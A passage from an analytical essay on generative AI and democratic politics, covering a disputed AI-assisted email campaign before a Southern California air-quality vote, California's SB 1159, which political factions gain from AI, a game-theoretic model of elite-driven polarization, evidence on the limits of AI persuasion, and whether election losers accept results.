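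The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform," according to a Los Angeles Times investigation in GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

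Critics call this astroturfing, meaning paid or centrally organized advocacy disguised as spontaneous support from citizens. Klink and CiviClick have themselves described a paid and centrally organized campaign. The dispute is over whether the people named on the emails agreed to send them.

The agency's staff contacted 172 of those people, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent an email, and three knew nothing about it. If those five were typical, the 95% confidence interval for the share of disowned emails would run from about 15% to 95%. But they may not have been typical, because people who discover a forged email in their name have more reason to reply. Among the 172, the number who had not sent an email could be anything from 3 to 170. The agency said it could not reach a definitive conclusion.

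A campaigner from the Sierra Club, which had itself supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). One email also looked suspicious because it thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, describes similar complaints elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people disowned emails from a campaign that used another company, Speak4.

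CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, also denies that it used AI in the Southern California campaign, but confirms that it offers AI tools to clients. The company says its platform normally asks supporters questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and AI uses the answers to tailor an email. If the campaign broadly worked this way, with or without AI, 20,000 emails came from people who agreed to send them after a paid firm approached them. Advocacy groups of all kinds have collected letters like this for years.

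Later accounts have made the case more dramatic. A coalition of California's local governments told the legislature that the consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had disowned them, although the staff's check had found three people who did.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink credited CiviClick with making "the ultimate difference," but in a sponsored article promoting the company, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. The board would have tied if one of the seven opponents had voted the other way, so even a small influence could have mattered.

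But board members had plenty of other reasons to vote no. The US attorney Bill Essayli had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Klink claimed the support of almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. The agency, South Coast AQMD, has published comment letters from nine cities, as well as from chambers of commerce, heater manufacturers and dozens of environmental and health organizations. Some board members are local elected officials, who would probably pay more attention to a neighboring mayor than to an email from a stranger.

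Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the rules, issued a statement on the day of the vote titled *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*. It blamed an industry misinformation campaign, months before the newspaper reported where the emails had come from. The emails may have changed the outcome, but the rules may well have failed without them.

Even if AI wrote every word, the campaign depended mostly on things a small group lacks. Clevinger said CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its own database, which implies a response rate of about 4%. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, the company ran a second round and got three times as many emails as in the first. He attributed the success partly to Klink's early start and the money he had raised. The tenants' group could get an equally good letter-writing tool today,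 but at the same response rate its 500 contacts would produce 20 emails.

Forgery does not require AI either. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Investigators later found that around 18 million were fake, including millions from a single college student. The fakes were easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique. AI can word every comment differently, which removes that clue and makes forgery safer for anyone with a list of names.

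### Checking who is real

California responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The law prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person has contacted a government agency. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), people may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person."

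This protects the tenant who needs help with a letter. Its effect is less clear for a volunteer who uses an AI agent to file comments for 200 neighbors with their permission. The new prohibition covers only fakes that involve AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, the prohibition would not have applied to the air district emails even if some were forged, though other laws against impersonation might have.

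Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials can't reliably tell who used AI without questioning people, which would discourage some from taking part. But Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, and the air district is considering human verification for every submission.

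Verifying who sent a letter would restore some of the letter's value, but it would also give organized groups back some of their old advantage. A well-funded campaign can guide its supporters through a verification form and call those who give up. A resident who belongs to no group has to complete the form alone, and one who fears a landlord or the immigration authorities may not want to give a name and address.

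### What cheap tools do not supply

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar argument about social media in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), which compares the American civil rights movement with recent protests such as the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange transport, food and sound equipment without digital tools. They learned to make decisions together through this tedious work, and politicians could see that people who could organize such a march could do other things too. The Gezi protesters gathered enormous crowds quickly, but had no agreed way to choose negotiators or change tactics. Tufekci concluded that a large protest is weaker evidence of a movement's strength than it used to be. AI-written letters pose the same problem, and a group that can produce its submission in ten minutes may skip the meeting where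 members would have argued about what to ask for.

Jen Schradie emphasized resources in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2019), a study of 34 North Carolina groups on both sides of a dispute over collective bargaining for public employees. Groups with more money, staff and formal hierarchy were much more active online, even though the tools were cheap or free. Working-class groups often lacked the time, skills and confidence to use them. The air district case fits this account well.

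The best reply, which also applies to Gibson's cycle, is that AI, unlike social media, can do some of the work itself. For a group without staff, it can write minutes and grant applications and draw up a rota for knocking on doors. Some disputes also don't need a movement. The couple in Kent wanted to stop one building conversion, and a good objection may be enough for that.

AI still can't make members trust each other or accept a compromise that half of them dislike, so its effect on a movement's strength depends on how people use the time it saves. If the tenants' secretary spends the free evening visiting neighbors, the group will be better organized. But a group that sends 500 AI-written letters and stops meeting may have nobody to call when the committee ignores the letters.

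## Which factions gain, and what that does to democratic stability

Generative AI mainly gives a first-time challenger writing and design work that they could not have paid for. A rich lobby already employs writers, so it mainly gains the ability to tailor messages to each person on its contact list.

| Faction | Main gain from AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers | Affordable writing, images and research | Few voters know them, and airtime is expensive |
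| Incumbents | Savings on office work | Caution, and little need to experiment |
| Wealthy interests | More versions of each message | Rich opponents can do the same |
| Suppressed oppositions | Speeches and news without a speaker on stage | Censorship, arrest and rigged counts |
| Extremist groups | Professional-looking propaganda in many languages | Small audiences, and removal by platforms |
| Governments | Persuasion combined with surveillance and police power | Courts, a free press and elections, where they work |

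Challengers probably gain the most relative to what they had before. Incumbents in the United States publish less AI content than challengers, and funding does not seem to explain the difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how AI use rose with funding. A politician who expects to win has little reason to take risks, so incumbents might catch up quickly once their seats look unsafe.

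Governments have the most resources to combine with AI. The Chinese police operation described earlier, for example, combined online posts with interrogations. Elected governments also have official channels with large audiences. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) notes that official White House accounts shared AI-generated images of the president as the pope.

### Suppressed oppositions

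Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison during the 2024 election campaign. In December 2023, his party held an online rally where an AI copy of his voice delivered a speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. After the February vote, the party released an AI-voiced victory speech. Independent candidates backed by his party won more seats than any single party, but his party's rivals formed the government and Khan stayed in prison.

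AI did not close a skill gap here, because Khan was already a famous speaker with millions of followers. It gave him back some of the access to them that he had lost in prison. An unknown dissident with the same software would have had no such audience. Using a synthetic voice also makes forgery easier, because supporters who are used to hearing it can't tell who wrote the words. Shortly before the vote, fake audio of Khan calling for a boycott circulated online, and his party had to disown it.

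AI can help unknown people more when they need to hide their identities. During the arrests that followed Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that no reporter had to appear on screen. Such uses don't help much against a government that controls the vote count.

### Extremist and violent groups

Extremists mostly seem to use AI to make their groups more attractive to people who already lean their way. *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), by the extremism research organization ISD, covers 883 posts, including 102 AI-generated music videos. ISD also found three invented female "influencers" who commented on current affairs. A group of angry young men would struggle to produce professional songs or find such spokeswomen, so AI makes up for skills and personnel the group lacks.

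Violent groups use similar methods. After the 2024 attack on a concert hall near Moscow, Islamic State supporters circulated news bulletins read by an AI-generated presenter. Safeguards in commercial models do little to prevent this, because extremists share instructions for getting around them or use downloadable models instead.

The amount of AI-generated political material does not show how much influence it has. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) found strong far-right views in about 70% of the AI images it examined from 4chan's politics board, but that board attracted far-right users long before AI. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) found that politically harmful AI images received only 0.1% of views on X during the election. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had few followers.

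### Willingness and skill

American parties seem to differ more in their willingness to use AI than in their ability to use it. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that, in a survey of campaign professionals, 61% of Republicans used AI to make images, video or audio, compared with 25% of Democrats. Democrats were ahead in using it for research (68% to 58%) and in having custom tools (29% to 23%). The percentages fit a sample of 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, so the lead in custom tools is probably eight Democrats against seven Republicans. The gap in making images, video or audio is unlikely to be due to chance.

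Democrats avoid AI even though, in the same survey, 86% of them expected it to become essential within one or two election cycles, compared with 65% of Republicans. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, which summarizes a New York Times report, gives two reasons for avoiding it besides their voters' skepticism: progressive groups get angry emails about AI, and unionized campaign staff worry about their jobs.

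Democrats may be overestimating how much voters would punish them for using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which Americans read about deceptive AI use by a Democratic or Republican candidate. Partisans disapproved when their own party was responsible, but they did not like the party any less, and neither did independents. Voters could still think less of the candidate.

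*How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* predicted in October 2025 that one side would do most of the AI campaigning and might gain a systematic advantage. The prediction was right about advertising, but up to 2025 the parties had differed little in their use of AI in candidates' own websites, posts and emails. A campaign's visible use of technology can also be misleading. According to Schneier on Security, Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data while relying heavily on digital advertising.

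German parties differed in their willingness to use generative AI, both in their formal commitments and in practice. Before the 2025 election, six established parties agreed to label AI-generated images, video and audio, and not to use deepfakes to put words in opponents' mouths. The far-right AfD and the left-wing populist BSW did not sign. In *A new face of political advertising?*, Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025) examined the major parties' Instagram posts from the last six weeks of the campaign and found that the AfD used AI-generated images significantly more than the others. Most of these images were photorealistic, and they often lacked a clear label.

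DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) reports that a far-right coalition used AI images despite having signed a code of conduct.

Sizoo, Che and colleagues interviewed 11 experts for *Why have far-right parties emerged as disproportionate adopters of generative AI?* and concluded that mainstream parties are held back by norms of accuracy and fear of alienating core voters, not by a lack of technical ability. Generative AI is also better suited to some messages, such as warnings of a frightening future, which can't be photographed. Bias in the models is a less convincing explanation. Sizoo and colleagues found that 17 language models leaned economically right on average, but most earlier studies had found a lean to the left, and rewording the questions changed the models' answers.

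Researchers can easily exaggerate such differences by combining data from several platforms. In the Canadian data, AI images made up 9.2% of the images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning ones across three platforms. But left-leaning accounts posted mostly on Bluesky, where AI images were rare on both sides. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%. Much of the overall gap therefore came from which platforms each side used.

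### More open elections

One hopeful argument is that challengers lose partly because their campaigns are worse, and that AI improves their campaigns more than incumbents'. Better campaigns win votes, so incumbents would become easier to remove and would have to respond more to voters.

Better campaigns may not win challengers enough votes to unseat incumbents. Incumbents also benefit from familiar names, loyal donors and, in some countries, favorably drawn districts, and better leaflets don't change these advantages. An incumbent who feels threatened may also change the rules, for example by banning AI satire.

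This outcome is most likely in competitive local races and primaries, where voters know little about either candidate and a challenger can reach most of them in person. It also requires courts that can stop incumbents from rewriting the rules.

### More parties, including some that reject the rules

Easier entry could also cause instability. If AI makes campaigning cheap, more parties can compete, and some will win seats under proportional electoral systems, which makes governments harder to form. Some of the new parties may reject court rulings or election results, and such parties may be more willing to use AI deceptively.

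Political scientists measure fragmentation with the effective number of parties, where s is each party's share of the seats:

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Suppose three parties hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the seats, so the effective number of parties (N) is 2.9. Any two of them can form a majority. If each loses a fifth of its seats and five new parties take 4% each, N rises to 4.4. The second and third parties now have only 48% between them, so they need a newcomer, which can demand a great deal despite holding only 4%.

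However, cheaper campaigning creates new parties only if voters want them. The Netherlands and Denmark have had many parties for decades and remain stable democracies. A new party may also bring dissatisfied citizens back into ordinary politics. AI helps moderate newcomers too, as Team Mirai's success in Japan suggests. Fragmentation becomes more dangerous when voters already distrust the established parties, the threshold for winning seats is low, and the other parties can't govern without a party that rejects democratic rules.

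### Entrenchment

If AI widens the gap, the leading party may use its money to reach more people and test more messages. Winning would then give it influence over broadcasters, electoral rules and perhaps model suppliers, which would help it win again.

However, rich parties usually have rich opponents, and extra spending brings diminishing returns. Money alone has not entrenched either party in the United States. Campaigns there spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle, yet the party holding the presidency lost it in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

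Entrenchment is more plausible where one party controls the state and can deny its opponents access to both audiences and AI models. In such countries, the ruling party may gain more from using AI to find and silence critics than from using it to persuade voters. Downloadable models and independent media would make entrenchment less likely.

### Why leaders might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) examines a different danger, that leaders who can persuade the public cheaply might deliberately divide it. In the model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies in each period, and events it can't predict determine which one it wants. It needs the support of at least half the public to enact a policy. The elite can pay to change public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. After a shift, opinion stays where it is until the elite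 changes it again.

Kunievsky treats the public as most polarized when it splits evenly and least polarized when everyone agrees. If p is the share that supports policy 1, one measure of polarization is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

Suppose 70% of people support policy 1, and the elite wants it too. There is a 50% chance that it will want policy 0 in the next period. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift, the elite chooses a new level of support, q, that minimizes

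(0.7 − q)² + ½(q − 0.5)²

The first term is the cost of moving opinion now, and the second is the expected cost of moving it the rest of the way to 50% later. The total is lowest at q = 0.63. The elite therefore weakens support for a policy it agrees with, because a later reversal will cost less.

In this example, the elite moves opinion from 70% to 50% only if doing so costs less than 1.5 times what getting its way once is worth. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, an elite that would have left opinion alone could start manipulating it. Over many periods, the public tends toward an even split, because the elite never pays to move opinion past the 50% it needs, and at 50% it can choose either policy without paying anything.

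Kunievsky also proves that cheaper persuasion speeds up this process, but only while holding the value of future opinion fixed. If persuasion will be cheap in the future too, preparing for a reversal is worth less. In the example above, once persuasion is cheap enough for the elite to act, making it even cheaper does not change the 63%. In Kunievsky's simulations, which let future costs fall as well, the elite still intervenes more often and reaches an even split sooner.

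A rival can give the elite in power a reason to avoid an even split in public opinion. Suppose elites A and B want opposite policies and take turns in power. A is in office and wants policy 1, which has 60% support. An even split would be easy for either elite to shift. A can instead raise support so high that reversing it would not be worthwhile for B, a position Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock." This gives A a 50% chance of getting its way while B is in office, when it would otherwise have none. A will therefore spend up to half the value of getting its way once.

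| Largest shift B would pay for | Support A needs | Cost to A, as a share of what getting its way once is worth | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 65% | 11% | Raise support to 65% |
| 30 points | 80% | 44% | Raise support to 80% |
| 40 points | 90% | 56% | Leave support at 60% |

As persuasion gets cheaper, faction A builds a broader consensus to keep its rival, B, out. Eventually, building a broad enough consensus costs too much, and A stops trying. When B wants the other policy, it can then pull the public to an even split. Rivalry can thus reduce polarization when persuasion is fairly expensive, but not when it is very cheap.

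The model leaves out much of what makes polarization dangerous. It measures how evenly people divide over a policy, which Kunievsky acknowledges does not capture hostility between groups. In the model, only the elite in power can persuade people, whereas a real opposition would try to persuade them too. The model also assumes that opinions don't change unless the elite changes them, which is doubtful for AI persuasion because most of its measured effect disappears within months. An elite that prepared the public for a reversal next year might have to persuade people again when the time came.

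The result is therefore most plausible where one elite dominates the media for years, its goals change unpredictably, and it has lasting influence over opinion, for instance through schools. This is still a theoretical possibility, because the paper does not test whether any elite behaves this way.

### If mass persuasion is hard

These arguments mostly assume that political actors can change many people's minds. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that they can. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates.

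In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay consider attention the main bottleneck. Voters already receive more political messages than they can absorb, and people who consume misinformation usually go looking for it. More supply would matter only if existing material left some demand unmet.

Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out large effects from AI, but not subtle ones. Data from 2024 support them. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. In India, AI content made up about 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. But Simon and Altay point out that few campaigns used AI for persuasion in 2024, so the data can't show what heavy use would do.

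Experiments from 2026 weaken one part of their case by showing that a conversation with an AI can change opinions far more than a typical advertisement, at least for a while. The part about attention is unaffected, because participants were paid to talk to the AI.

If a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to talk to its AI in the final week, and each conversation had the 21-point effect of the open conversation about basic income, the overall result would move by about 1 point. The effect of nearly 4 points found for presidential candidates would move it by only 0.2 points, even if the whole effect carried over into votes. Ballot proposals are therefore more exposed to this kind of persuasion than elections between well-known candidates, but neither shift is large enough to entrench a party.

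The objection most weakens Kunievsky's argument, which requires an elite to change the opinions of whole populations, and the version of entrenchment that relies on persuasion. Entrenchment through surveillance and censorship doesn't require changing many minds. Small elections could still become more open, because a few hundred votes matter in them. The argument about new parties is also harder to dismiss, because a party may need only 5% of voters to enter parliament. Violent groups need even fewer people. If a group's video reached 10 million people and one in 100,000 joined, the group would gain 100 recruits, which no election study would detect.

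### Whether losers accept the result

Adam Przeworski, a political scientist, argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that losers accept elections partly because they expect another chance to win. In a simple version of this idea, a losing party accepts the result if

q > r − c

Here q is the party's chance of winning the next election, r is the chance that resisting would bring it to power, and c is the harm it would suffer by resisting, as a share of the value of holding power. If r is 50% and c is 20%, the party accepts defeat as long as its chance of winning the next election is above 30%. AI that makes elections more open could raise a weak party's chance from 25% to 35% and give it a reason to wait. Entrenchment would lower that chance and give the party more reason to resist.

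Party leaders act on their perceived chances of winning, so AI could affect democratic stability even if it changed no votes. A party that thinks its rival's AI can manipulate anyone may see little point in contesting another election. Simon and Altay warn that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

One-sided use could make this worse. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats presented Republican AI ads as a sign that the party doesn't care about the truth. The accusation may be fair when a video is fabricated, but after a narrow defeat it could also give the losing side a reason to reject the result.

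Genuine evidence may also become less persuasive. A politician can dismiss a real recording as an AI fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay see only limited evidence that this works better than an ordinary denial. But FiftyPlusOne describes a study in which AI disclaimers, placed on both real and fake videos, made voters more distrustful of videos. A false claim that footage of an honest vote count came from AI might have a similar effect.

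Attempts to correct manipulation can also make people less willing to accept the outcome. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu won the first round. Its reasons included the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. Nobody had established how many votes this changed, and Georgescu called the decision a coup. Losers are more likely to accept a close result if a court or election authority that both sides trust can investigate claims of manipulation quickly and publish its evidence.
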